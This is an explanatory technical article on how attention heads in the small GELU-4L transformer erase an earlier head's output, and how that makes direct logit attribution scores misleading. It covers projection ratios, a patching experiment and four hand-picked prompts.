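# Dao et al. (2023): how attention heads that erase earlier outputs can mislead direct logit attribution

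## What is direct logit attribution, and what does it assume?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a method for finding which parts of a language model push it towards a particular next word. In 2023 James Dao, Yeu-Tong Lau, Can Rager and Jett Janiak found a case where it misleads. In GELU-4L, a four-layer research model, six attention heads remove most of what one earlier head writes, but DLA still attributes to that head a contribution that is largely gone before the model produces its output.

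Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a method used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. They need to find out which parts of a model matter for a given behaviour, and DLA takes less compute than most other ways of doing this.

### Authors and versions

The project came out of two training programmes for AI safety researchers, ARENA 2.0 (the Alignment Research Engineering Accelerator) and the spring 2023 cohort of SERI MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars). Rager's page on the project describes it as the ARENA capstone.

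The four first published their results on the forum LessWrong on 30 August 2023, in a post titled *An adversarial example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023). It lists Rager first, then Lau, Dao and Janiak. An arXiv preprint listing Dao first followed in October 2023. They revised it in November 2023 and again in December 2024, and it has four versions in all. In 2024 they also presented the work at two workshops. One was on mechanistic interpretability at the machine learning conference ICML, and its record lists Janiak first. The other was the seventh BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Miami in November. The BlackboxNLP paper is Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

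The author order changed between versions, so the same work is now cited under two names. Some readers know it as Dao et al. (2023), while *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on reading transformers directly, cites it as Janiak et al. (2024). All four authors declare equal contribution; Janiak proposed and led the project, and the other three ran most of the experiments. The versions also differ in wording and in some of their numbers. When a later component reads what an earlier one wrote and writes out its negative, the 2023 post calls this "clean-up" and the BlackboxNLP paper calls it "erasure".

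### The residual stream and what a head does to it

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The heads and MLPs are the model's components.

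DLA rests on a description of this architecture by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream. The sum starts as the embedding, the vector that encodes the token and its position. Each component reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. If e is the embedding and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of all the components at one position, the final state of the stream there is

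x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A transformer's residual stream does no processing of its own and only accumulates what the layers add to it. Elhage and colleagues note that this is unusual, since even residual image networks, the most similar architecture in wide use, apply non-linear functions to their stream or whenever a layer reads from it.

An attention head adds to it in three steps. First the head multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix V, which yields one value vector per position. Then it mixes those vectors according to its attention pattern, a table of weights that fixes how much position i takes from each position j up to and including itself. Last, it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix O and adds the result to the stream at position i:

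output at position i = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (V · xⱼ)

The head calculates the weights Aᵢⱼ separately, by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from position j. A determines which positions the head reads from, and the product of O and V determines what information it moves from them. An earlier component can therefore influence a later head's queries, keys or values. Influence through the values is called V-composition. It matters for erasure because a head that takes in an earlier output as a value can write that output back with its sign reversed.

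### How the scores come out of one run

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore work with the logit difference between two candidate tokens. This equals the difference in their log probabilities, because each token's log probability is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for the whole vocabulary. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for an interpretability library, uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". Over eight such prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for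 the right name is on average about 3.5 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable. The difference also isolates the choice between the two names, because evidence that a name should come next, rather than "the" or "her", affects both logits alike.

Now write d for the unembedding vector of " Mary" minus that of " John". If the model had no normalisation step, the logit difference would be the dot product of d with x, and since x is a sum, the dot product would split into one term per component. Normalisation gets in the way a little. It subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by the standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and bias. Every one of these operations is linear (or adds a constant) apart from the division, because σ depends on the whole stream at once. DLA deals with this by taking σ from the run in question and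 holding it fixed. With the mean subtraction and the learned scale folded into d,

logit difference = (d · e + d · c₁ + d · c₂ + … + d · cₙ) / σ + constant

The term d · cₖ / σ is the DLA score of component k. The score is positive when the component's output points towards " Mary" and negative when it points towards " John". The constant comes from the learned bias and isn't attributed to any component. In the TransformerLens example, it favours " John" by about one logit regardless of the sentence.

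The equation holds exactly for the run that supplied σ, and the scores add up to the model's real output. Errors can only come from inferring more from a single term than the equation supports, for instance by treating it as how much the output would fall if the component were removed.

Direct logit attribution takes little compute. It can score every component in the model from one forward pass with the internal activations saved. By contrast, testing the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small by intervention would take at least one further run for each head. The output is also a natural place to start, according to TransformerLens, because training optimises it directly and so its meaning is clear. An analyst can find the components that write the answer, then work backwards through the components they depend on.

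### The method in use: indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards in this way to learn how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that accounts for a behaviour.

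They used an intervention, path patching, as their main way to find the heads that act directly on the output. It identified three heads that strongly raise the logit difference, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), and two that lower it, L10H7 and L11H10. To see what the first three were writing, they took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of each name. This is a DLA score without the normalisation, which they report was complicated to approximate and gave similar plots when they did. Over 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. Based on this result and a check on the heads' weights, they called the three "name mover heads".

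The TransformerLens notebook retraces the study more quickly and less rigorously, starting with DLA. It describes two ways the model could solve the task. The model might gather both names at the last position and then delete the repeated one, probably with an MLP layer, or it might have heads that attend only to the right name and copy it. DLA offers a quick test, since high scores for MLP layers would favour deletion and high scores for heads that attend to " Mary" would favour copying. Copying turned out to be right, but the example shows how heavily an interpretation can depend on DLA scores.

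### Direct effect and total effect

A component influences the output in more than one way. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts this in a line of algebra. Let a be the output of one head, U the unembedding, and R(a) everything that later layers add after the head has written. Leaving out normalisation,

logits = U · a + U · R(a)

The first term is the head's direct effect, the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later component. DLA measures only this effect. The second term contains the indirect effect, which comes from the part of R(a) that changes when a changes. Later layers would have written much of R(a) anyway. The total effect includes both the direct and indirect effects. It is the change in the model's output when someone alters the component and lets all the later ones respond.

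Measuring a total effect requires an intervention, and the standard one is activation patching. The analyst runs the model on one text and saves an activation, then runs the model on a second text, replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of the swap is the resulting change in the logit difference. Replacing the activation with a vector of zeros is called zero ablation. Wang and colleagues preferred to substitute an average activation from similar sentences. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a fixed offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

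Path patching is narrower because it changes only what a component sends along chosen routes and freezes the others. Wang and colleagues used it to separate direct from indirect effects, but their definition of a direct effect differs slightly from DLA's. Their direct path to the logits excludes other attention heads but can pass through MLP layers.

Direct and total effects can differ a great deal. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. The three heads have some of the largest direct effects in the model, but removing them hardly matters. In that case, later heads respond to the loss of an earlier output, whereas with erasure they respond to its presence, so the two effects differ even in an intact model.

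### The assumption that what is written stays written

DLA scores an early head's direct effect by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding, as if the head were in the last layer. Janiak and colleagues say the method assumes continuity of the residual stream, meaning that a direction written by a component stays in the stream for the rest of the forward pass. A later component can cancel that direction by adding the opposite vector. The first component's output is still a term in the sum that makes up the stream, so its DLA score doesn't change.

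Elhage and colleagues gave reasons to expect such cancellation in 2021, before anyone had measured it. They argued that information persists in the stream unless a layer actively deletes it, so the stream's dimensions work somewhat like memory. They thought this memory was probably in short supply. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one, and the stream has to carry information from them to just as many neurons in later layers. Elhage and colleagues therefore conjectured that some components do "memory management", clearing dimensions that earlier layers have finished using so that later layers can reuse them.

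Two patterns in the weights hinted that some components erase earlier outputs. First, some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they activate when a certain direction is present in the residual stream and then write against it. Second, some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have a combined matrix OV with large negative eigenvalues. If a head attends only to its own position, its output is OV · x. If OV also has an eigenvalue of −1 for some direction, the head's output in that direction is the negative of what was already there, and the two cancel completely.

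This evidence from the weights is suggestive but not conclusive. Weights show what a component could do to a direction, but not how often that direction appears in real text or how much of it survives. Elhage and colleagues also cautioned that the deletion might be conditional, happening only in some cases. That would be different from routinely freeing up space, because a head that removes a name the sentence has ruled out is taking part in the prediction.

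They also observed that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small share of the residual stream's dimensions, particularly in wide models. If an early head writes only in directions that the unembedding barely reads, its DLA score is close to zero, and erasing its output later has no noticeable effect on the scores. Erasure distorts the scores only when the erased output would directly raise or lower the logits of particular tokens.

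### The model: GELU-4L

Dao et al. looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a model small enough to follow every output from layer to layer. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, had trained it as one of a set of models for interpretability research. It follows the design of GPT-2, with learned position embeddings and layer normalisation, and is named after its four layers and the GELU activation function in its MLPs. Each layer has eight attention heads and one MLP, and the residual stream has 512 dimensions. The embedding and unembedding are separate matrices, so the vector that represents a token in the input need not resemble the one that scores it in the output. The training data was 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code.

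## How did the authors show that later heads erase an earlier head's output?

Dao and colleagues define erasure as three steps within a single forward pass:

1. A component writes a vector to the residual stream.
2. Later components use that vector in their own computations.
3. A component further on reads the vector and writes its negative, which clears it from the stream.

The early versions of the paper add a fourth step, in which the rest of the model uses the cleared direction. Later components might write new, unrelated information there. The unembedding might also read the direction, so its final contents would affect the logits. The authors left this step to future work, and their experiments cover only the removal.

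### The projection ratio

To detect erasure, an analyst needs to know how much of an earlier output is still in the stream at a later point. Dao and colleagues measure this with the projection ratio. For two vectors a and b,

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

In their experiments, b is the output of the writing head, L0H2, and a is either the residual stream at some later point or the output of another component. Any vector a is the sum of PR(a, b) times b and a remainder perpendicular to b, so the ratio PR(a, b) measures how much of b is present in a. A ratio of 1 means that a contains b in full, 0 means that a has no component in b's direction, and a negative ratio means that a's component along b points the opposite way.

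Suppose the writing head outputs b = (2, 0), and the residual stream afterwards is (2, 1), where the 1 comes from other components. The dot product of the stream with b is 4, and ‖b‖² is 4, so the ratio is 1. A later head then adds (−1.8, 0.3). That output's ratio is −3.6 / 4 = −0.9. The stream becomes (0.2, 1.3), and its ratio drops to 0.4 / 4 = 0.1.

The ratios add up to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Ratios for a fixed b always add because the dot product is linear, so an analyst can divide a fall in the stream's ratio among the components that caused it. The 0.3 does not affect the ratio. A head can erase one thing and write something else in the same output.

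Cosine similarity, a more common measure, lacks this property because it depends only on the angle between two vectors. The outputs (−1.8, 0.3) and (−0.18, 0.03) both have a cosine of about −0.99 with b, but the first removes 90% of b and the second removes 9%.

The projection ratio measures only one direction, so a ratio of 0 could mean that the model has moved the information elsewhere in the residual stream rather than erased it, as Dao and colleagues acknowledge. The ratio also includes everything that lies along b, whichever component put it there.

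### L0H2's output disappears in layer 2

Dao et al. ran GELU-4L on 300 samples from its training data, each 1,024 tokens long. To check whether each component's output was still in the residual stream later on, they measured the ratio before and after each attention layer and MLP, then took the median over all samples and positions (about 307,000 values). They found L0H2 this way.

Before layer 0, the residual stream holds only the embedding, and its ratio with L0H2's output is about 0. The ratio rises to about 1 after layer 0's attention heads write to the stream. It isn't exactly 1 because the other heads in that layer write vectors that aren't quite at right angles to L0H2's. The ratio stays near 1 until the end of layer 1, so neither layer 0's MLP nor layer 1 removes much of L0H2's output. After layer 2's attention heads, the ratio is 0.12, according to the third arXiv version.

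Only the eight heads of layer 2 write to the stream between those last two measurements, so they must have caused the fall. Dao and colleagues calculated each head's own ratio and found that heads 2 to 7 consistently write against L0H2. Added together, these six erasing heads have a median ratio of −0.907 in the third version, with quartiles of −1.128 and −0.700. (The early versions give the median as −0.903.)

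Subtracting 0.907 from 1 leaves 0.093, which is close to the measured 0.12. We shouldn't expect an exact match, because medians don't add up the way single values do, and heads 0 and 1 of layer 2 also write some output. If the six heads removed equal shares, each would remove about 15% of L0H2's output, so an analyst who looked at only one of them could easily miss that the output almost vanishes.

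### Do the heads respond to L0H2, or merely oppose it?

The measurements so far show that layer 2 writes against L0H2's output, but not that it does so because the output is there. Both components might read the token embedding, for example, and respond to it in opposite ways. Layer 2 might also add a fixed vector to every text through its bias terms, and that vector might point against L0H2's output. This is a serious possibility because L0H2's output seems to depend little on the words in the text, in which case a fixed vector could cancel much of it.

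Other researchers have met the same problem in larger models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) interprets a negative cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream as a sign that the layer is erasing features. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found neighbouring layers whose outputs oppose each other far more than independent vectors would, but they say this alone does not establish causality. They therefore ran interventions to check whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one.

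Dao and colleagues also intervened by subtracting L0H2's output from the value input of the six erasing heads, while leaving those heads' queries and keys alone. (In the early versions, they did this to all eight heads of layer 2.) The attention patterns in layer 2 therefore stay the same, and L0H2's output remains in the stream, so there is still something to erase. Deleting L0H2 from the whole model would have been a poorer test, because it would have changed the attention patterns and taken away the vector whose removal they wanted to measure.

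| Point in the forward pass | Ratio in the intact run | Ratio in the patched run |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| After layer 0's attention heads | about 1 | about 1 |
| End of layer 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| After layer 2's attention heads | 0.12 | 0.91 |

The patch acts only in layer 2, so the two runs are identical up to the end of layer 1. In layer 2, the ratio stays at 0.91 in the patched run. This result shows that most of the removal depends on the heads taking in L0H2's output as a value, so a fixed vector can't be the main cause.

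In the third version, the authors attribute around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 to V-composition, the path by which an earlier output enters a later head's values, but they don't show the arithmetic. The ratio after layer 2 is 0.91 with the patch and 0.12 without it, so the patch prevents a fall of 0.79. If the ratio before layer 2 were exactly 1, the whole fall in the intact run would be 0.88, and the share would be 90%. A starting ratio of about 1.05, which would fit their description of it as roughly 1, gives 85%. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

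Several things could account for the rest. The erasing heads may add a constant that happens to point against L0H2's output. They may also respond to a version of that output passed on by something in layer 1, which the patch leaves in place. In the third version, heads 0 and 1 of layer 2 also still receive L0H2's output.

The patched ratio falls from 0.91 after layer 2, probably because the patch is narrow. It hides L0H2's output from the value inputs of a few heads, but layer 2's MLP and all of layer 3 still read a stream that contains it, and they can also write outputs that cancel it. In the intact run, little of it would remain by then. The later part of the patched run therefore shows how the model behaves when the usual erasure fails, while the measurement taken straight after layer 2's attention heads tests what those heads do.

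### The formula for V-composition

Subtracting L0H2's output is a zero ablation that affects only the heads' values, and zero is a less arbitrary choice here than usual. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its value input, apart from the normalisation. Subtracting L0H2's output from the input therefore subtracts one term from the head's output and leaves the other terms as they were. For an erasing head c, Dao and colleagues write that term as

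Σᵢ hᵢʷ Aᵢᶜ W_OVᶜ

The superscript w stands for the writing head, L0H2, and hᵢʷ is its output at position i after layer 2's normalisation. Aᵢᶜ is head c's attention weight from the position where it is writing to position i. W_OVᶜ is the product of head c's value and output matrices. The matrix comes last because Dao et al. treat vectors as rows. The sum runs over the current position and every earlier one.

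Because of the sum over positions, the erasing heads work from a weighted average of L0H2's outputs at many positions. They can therefore cancel its output at a given position only if that output is similar to the average, a consequence that Dao et al. don't spell out.

For example, suppose an erasing head reverses the sign of whatever it reads and divides its attention equally between two positions. If L0H2 wrote (2, 0) at both, the average is (2, 0), so the head writes (−2, 0) and completely cancels L0H2's output at the current position. If L0H2 instead wrote (2, 0) at the earlier position and (0, 2) at the current one, the average is (1, 1) and the head writes (−1, −1). Its projection ratio against the current output is −0.5, so half of that output remains. The head also adds −1 in a direction where L0H2 wrote nothing at this position.

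A head could avoid the problem by attending only to its own position, much like the heads that Elhage and colleagues suspected of deleting information. If the heads in GELU-4L attend more widely and still erase L0H2's output, that implies L0H2 writes nearly the same vector at all the positions they attend to. Comparing L0H2's outputs at different positions would test this inference from the formula.

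### What L0H2 probably does

Dao and colleagues say that L0H2's function isn't totally clear, but that it resembles a positional information head, which passes each token's position in the text to later components. The output of such a head would change little with the wording and gradually from one position to the next, as the formula seems to require.

Transformers can work out position without position embeddings, although a head of this kind may seem redundant in GELU-4L, which already has them. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda trained a toy transformer with no position embeddings to predict the previous token, and found that a two-layer model could re-derive the positions.

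One way for a model to track its position in a text relies on the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head scores all of them about equally, each receives a weight of roughly 1/n at position n. A marker that opens every text and always has the same value vector then supplies about half of the head's output at position 2, a tenth at position 10 and a thousandth at position 1,000. The marker's share therefore indicates the current position.

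If L0H2 works like this, later heads could easily erase its output using what they read from nearby positions, at least further into a text. The marker's share halves between positions 10 and 20 but falls by only 2% between positions 500 and 510, so an average over several positions would match the local output less closely near the start.

The three experiments don't identify which components use L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it. The ratio of about 1 through layer 1 shows that the output is available, but not that any component reads it. The experiments therefore provide less support for the second step of the definition, use, than for writing and removal.

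### The spread across positions

The quartiles show that the cancellation is only approximate. At a quarter of positions, the six heads together subtract more than 1.128 times L0H2's output. Where the stream's ratio was 1 beforehand, this leaves a small amount of the output with its sign reversed. At another quarter of positions, they subtract less than 0.7 times the output, and a good part of it remains.

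Dao and colleagues believe that most of this spread comes from differences between positions rather than texts, but they didn't measure this. Their quartiles pool all positions and samples, which mixes the two sources. Comparing the spread across texts at a fixed position with the spread across positions within one text would separate them.

The cause of the spread helps show whether the erasure is routine or conditional, a distinction Elhage and colleagues had drawn. If the amount removed varied mainly with the text, the heads might be responding to its content. Variation by position fits a routine process that runs on any text. The formula gives some reason to expect variation by position, since a head at the first position can read only from that position, while a head at the thousandth can average over a thousand positions.

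### Did the model need the space?

The title of the arXiv paper calls the behaviour memory management, after the conjecture by Elhage and colleagues that the residual stream has limited bandwidth. The experiments show that later heads erase an earlier head's output, but they don't show that anything reuses the freed space, so the bandwidth explanation remains untested.

Erasure could benefit even a model with spare room in its residual stream. If part of L0H2's output lies along directions that the unembedding reads, leaving it in the stream would raise some tokens' logits and lower others for no useful reason. Removing it after use would prevent this. The early versions allow for something similar in their fourth step, where the unembedding may read the cleared direction.

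Patrawala and colleagues propose another reason for layers to oppose each other, which they call "propose-and-reject", where one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. They favour this explanation for their own models because the reversal mostly happens in the very next layer. If the purpose were to free capacity or to discard something that was only briefly useful, they argue, several layers could use the information before it was removed. GELU-4L fits those two explanations better. L0H2's output lasts through layer 1 before heads in layer 2 remove it, and they remove it across randomly chosen text, with little sign of selecting between good and bad candidates. The timing suggests that the output has served its purpose, but it can't show whether the model benefits from the freed capacity or from the removal of a stale signal.

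Erasing L0H2's output may also free little space. If the head writes nearly the same vector at most positions, as the formula suggests, its output takes up only a few of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, and erasing it frees no more than those.

To support the bandwidth explanation, researchers would need to find a later component that writes different information into the cleared direction, and another that reads it from there. They could also use the patched run, which blocks most of the erasure in layer 2. If later components need the cleared space, they should function less well while L0H2's output still occupies it. Worse predictions alone would not prove this, because the leftover output could also shift the logits directly.

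## How does erasure make direct logit attribution misleading?

DLA gives an output the same score whether later heads erase it or it reaches the end of the model. The two-dimensional example used earlier to explain the projection ratio shows how large this error can be once we add two candidate tokens. The difference between their unembedding vectors, d, is (0.5, 0.2), and we leave out normalisation.

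| Component | Output | DLA score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing head | (2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Other components | (0, 1) | 0.20 |
| Erasing head | (−1.8, 0.3) | −0.90 + 0.06 = −0.84 |
| Final stream | (0.2, 1.3) | 0.36 |

The scores correctly add up to the model's actual logit difference. But an analyst ranking the components by score would conclude that the writing head is the main reason the model prefers one token, and that the erasing head works against that choice.

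If we remove the writing head, the erasing head has nothing to erase and writes only (0, 0.3). The stream then ends at (0, 1.3), for a logit difference of 0.26. Although the writing head's score is 1.00, removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.10, which is the contribution of the tenth of its output that survives erasure. The erasing head's score of −0.84 is also misleading. It is the sum of −0.90 from cancelling the writing head's contribution and 0.06 from the erasing head's own contribution, which has the opposite sign to the score.

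This error arises only if the erasing head's output depends on the writing head's output. If the erasing head wrote (−1.8, 0.3) regardless of what else was in the stream, removing the writing head would leave (−1.8, 1.3). The logit difference would fall from 0.36 to −0.64, a drop of exactly 1.00, which matches the DLA score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, make the same point with an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7x. If the early component causes the subtraction, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3x. If a third component causes both, they don't call it erasure. The patching experiment in GELU-4L showed that the six erasing heads depend on L0H2's output, as this DLA error requires.

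A gap between a component's score and the cost of removing it isn't enough to establish erasure, though. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe two simple circuits in which removing a component makes no difference to the output:

- **Erasure:** the component writes x and a later one writes −x. The output is zero with or without the component.
- **Self-repair:** the component supplies the whole output, and a backup supplies the same value if the component is missing.

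In the intact model, the backed-up component contributes its full score and the erased component contributes nothing. *Through the Looking Glass* reports a gap between scores and the effect of removal in a 12-layer model, where removing the 4, 16 or 64 highest-scoring components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their scores. Its author, Mark Oskin, attributes the shortfall to the remaining components computing something different after the removal, an explanation that fits both the erasure and backup circuits.

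### Do the scores cancel on ordinary text?

Dao and colleagues looked for cancelling scores in GELU-4L on 30 samples from its training data. At every position, they took the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, for a total of about 30,000 differences. For each, they calculated L0H2's DLA score and the sum of the six erasing heads' scores.

The correlation between L0H2's score and the erasing heads' total was weak, at r = −0.159. This figure appears in the 2023 versions but not in the third or fourth arXiv version. Dao et al. explain that the erasing heads probably do many other things, which also affect their scores. L0H2's score accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in the total (the square of r). An analyst would normally see these scores, but would probably not notice the erasure by comparing them.

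Dao et al. then scored only the part of the six heads' output that comes from L0H2 through V-composition. The correlation between this score and L0H2's own was −0.716 in the early versions of the paper and −0.702 in the later ones. The later versions also report a slope of −0.613, so when L0H2's score for a token pair is one logit higher, the V-composition part's score is on average about 0.61 logits lower.

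Perfect erasure would make both the correlation and the slope −1. If L0H2 writes b and the erasing heads write exactly −b, their score for any pair of tokens is −(d · b) / σ, the negative of L0H2's score. Heads that always removed exactly a tenth of the output would still have a correlation of −1, but their slope would be only −0.1. If they instead removed the right amount on average, but inconsistently, the slope would be −1 and the correlation would be weaker. In GELU-4L, both values are between −1 and 0, which fits the paper's description of L0H2's contribution as mostly cancelled.

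### How much does the correlation add?

This result isn't fully independent of the projection ratios, because a DLA score is a dot product. If the erasing heads' output contains −0.9 times L0H2's output, then their score must contain −0.9 times L0H2's score. Only the rest of their output, which is at right angles to L0H2's, could make their total score differ from that value.

A simplified case shows how close the two measurements are. Suppose L0H2 wrote the same vector w everywhere, and V-composition always produced the same vector c in response. The two scores would then be d · w and d · c, each divided by σ, and they would vary mainly because the candidate tokens, and so d, vary. If d pointed in every direction equally often, the slope would be

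(w · c) / ‖w‖²

which is the projection ratio of c on w. The correlation would be the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The study would simply be measuring the erasure again in different units.

Real token directions aren't spread evenly, so the study adds a useful test of whether the cancellation holds in the directions that separate likely next tokens. The cancellation does hold there, but perhaps less completely than in the residual stream as a whole. In the patching experiment, V-composition accounted for a fall of about 0.79 in the projection ratio, compared with a slope of 0.61 here. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from medians and the other from a fitted line.

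One possible reason for the difference is that the erasing heads take as input an average of L0H2's outputs across positions. Anything L0H2 writes at only one position would then change its own score there but barely affect the erasing heads' scores, which would flatten the slope and weaken the correlation.

The 30,000 points also come from only 30 texts, and L0H2's output seems to change little between neighbouring positions, so the effective sample is smaller than 30,000. The correlation is too strong for this to cast doubt on its sign, but its exact value is less certain than it would be with 30,000 independent points.

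### Four prompts chosen to mislead

Dao and colleagues built their adversarial examples in the opposite order from a normal analysis. They first chose four tokens, " bottom", " State", " __" and " Church", and then wrote prompts for which GELU-4L ranks one of them first. An analyst can do this for any head by searching for tokens whose unembedding vectors happen to line up with the head's output.

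| Prompt | Top two predictions | Logit difference | Ratio of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | " bottom", " top" | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | " State", " University" | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| "class MyClass:", then an indented "def" on the next line | " __", " get" | 3.02 | 20 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | " Church", " church" | 0.94 | 2.6 |

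According to the third version, L0H2's DLA score on these prompts is between 0.25 and 1.0 logits. Taken at face value, this score means that the head multiplies the odds of the top prediction over the runner-up by 1.28 to 2.7. That would be a substantial contribution from one of the model's 32 attention heads, so an analyst studying how GELU-4L completes "Michigan State" might well include L0H2 in the circuit.

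Dao et al. then replaced L0H2's input with its input from unrelated text of the same length, using 300 such texts for each prompt. L0H2's score for the original pair of tokens didn't change. For comparison, they did the same to the attention head with the highest score besides L0H2 on each prompt, and those four heads' scores changed greatly.

To complete the cupboard prompt correctly, the model has to use the fact that "top" has already appeared. If "bottom" came first instead, the correct completion would be " top", but L0H2's score would presumably still favour " bottom" by the same amount. The head therefore can't be helping to determine which word is missing.

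The comparison with other heads makes this argument look a little stronger than it is. The authors picked those heads because they scored highest on the original prompts, so we would expect their scores to drop on almost any other text. L0H2's stability is stronger evidence than the comparison.

### What the input swap leaves open

The authors argue that a head is extremely unlikely to improve these predictions directly without using information about the tokens. They conclude that L0H2 doesn't contribute directly to the predictions, despite its scores.

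The swap supports only the narrower conclusion that L0H2's score doesn't depend on the text. A component can affect the output without depending on the text, much as GPT-2 small's learned bias towards " John" shifts the probabilities in every sentence. If no later head erased L0H2's output, it could likewise act as a fixed bias towards certain tokens.

The replacement texts also had the same number of tokens as the prompts, so L0H2 was still writing at the same position. If the head passes on positional information, as Dao et al. suspect, its output should persist after this swap. Using texts of different lengths would show whether its apparent support for " bottom" or " Church" changes with position.

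Four selected prompts are enough to prove that L0H2's score can mislead, but they don't show how often it would do so in practice. Dao et al. deliberately looked for good examples, and even a fixed output will line up with some tokens in a large vocabulary. They weakened the claim in their abstract accordingly. In 2023 they wrote that their findings suggest DLA "provides misleading results", but in the 2024 workshop abstract they wrote only that it "can show misleading results".

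### Does L0H2 have a direct effect?

In the third version of their paper, Dao and colleagues state that L0H2 has no direct effect on the four predictions. This is wrong under the usual definition of direct effect, which Rushing and Nanda also use, because the DLA score is the direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues reach nearly the same definition through an intervention. They replace a component's output a with some other vector ã, hold every other component at its original value, and measure the change in the logit. With σ fixed, this gives

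direct effect of the replacement = DLA score of ã − DLA score of a

If ã is zero, the size of the change equals the component's DLA score. In the toy example, removing the writing head while holding the erasing head's output at (−1.8, 0.3) lowers the logit difference by 1.00. This result doesn't depend on how the erasing head would have responded, because the definition holds its output fixed.

The formula also suggests a sense in which the paper's statement is true. If ã is what the component writes on a different text, the direct effect is the difference between two scores. For L0H2 those scores are about the same, so its direct effect, which is exactly what the input swap measures, is close to zero. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda both treat the score of ã as negligible in most cases, because a head's output on an unrelated text usually has little to do with the original answer. L0H2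 is an exception because its output on an unrelated text supports the answer about as much as its output on the original text.

However, this second meaning of "no direct effect" is unrelated to erasure. Suppose the writing head in the toy example outputs (2, 0) on every text. The table compares what an analyst would measure with and without the erasing head.

| Measurement on the writing head | Erasing head present | No erasing head |
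|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, compared with removing the output | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total effect, compared with removing the output | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Direct effect, compared with the output on another text | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect, compared with the output on another text | 0 | 0 |

Only the total effect of removal differs between the two columns. The input swap would give the same result in a model that never erased anything, so it can't show that later heads cancelled L0H2's contribution on these prompts.

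A more defensible claim is that L0H2 has a direct effect unrelated to the content of the prompts, and that later heads probably cancel most of it. This also fits better with the rest of the third version, where Dao et al. advise analysts to expect the direct and indirect effects of an erased output to cancel out, which can only happen if there is a direct effect.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects where an analyst looks for the mistake. DLA measures L0H2's direct effect correctly, and the mistake is to treat that effect as the head's contribution to the prediction. McGrath and colleagues give a similar warning about layers whose output later MLPs partly undo, and say that analysts should also consider the effect of those MLPs. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is when it has a high direct effect but removing it changes nothing. The question is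 hard for a head with a backup, because the head does supply the answer in the intact model. It is easier for an erased output, because most of that output is missing from the final residual stream even without an intervention.

### Was the output erased on these four prompts?

The evidence that later heads cancel L0H2's score on the four prompts is indirect. It comes from the projection ratios and the correlation study, which both use training samples. Neither the 2023 versions nor the third version reports L0H2's total effect on the four prompts.

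The training samples may be a poor guide here because the prompts are so short. The longest has eleven words, so the model makes all four predictions within roughly the first 20 positions. The projection ratios are medians over texts of 1,024 tokens. Those early positions make up only about 2% of each text, so erasure could be much weaker there without noticeably changing the medians. This is plausible because the output of a positional head would probably change fastest near the start of a text.

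If we replaced L0H2's output with zeros on each prompt (zero ablation), the change in the logit difference could be hard to interpret. If the MLP in layer 0 or the components in layer 1 use L0H2's output, removing it would disrupt them. A large change could then mean that the head's information is useful, even if later heads completely erase its direct contribution. Zero ablation can also change the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one late head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, reduced the normalisation factor on every token they examined, which scales up the contributions of all the remaining components.

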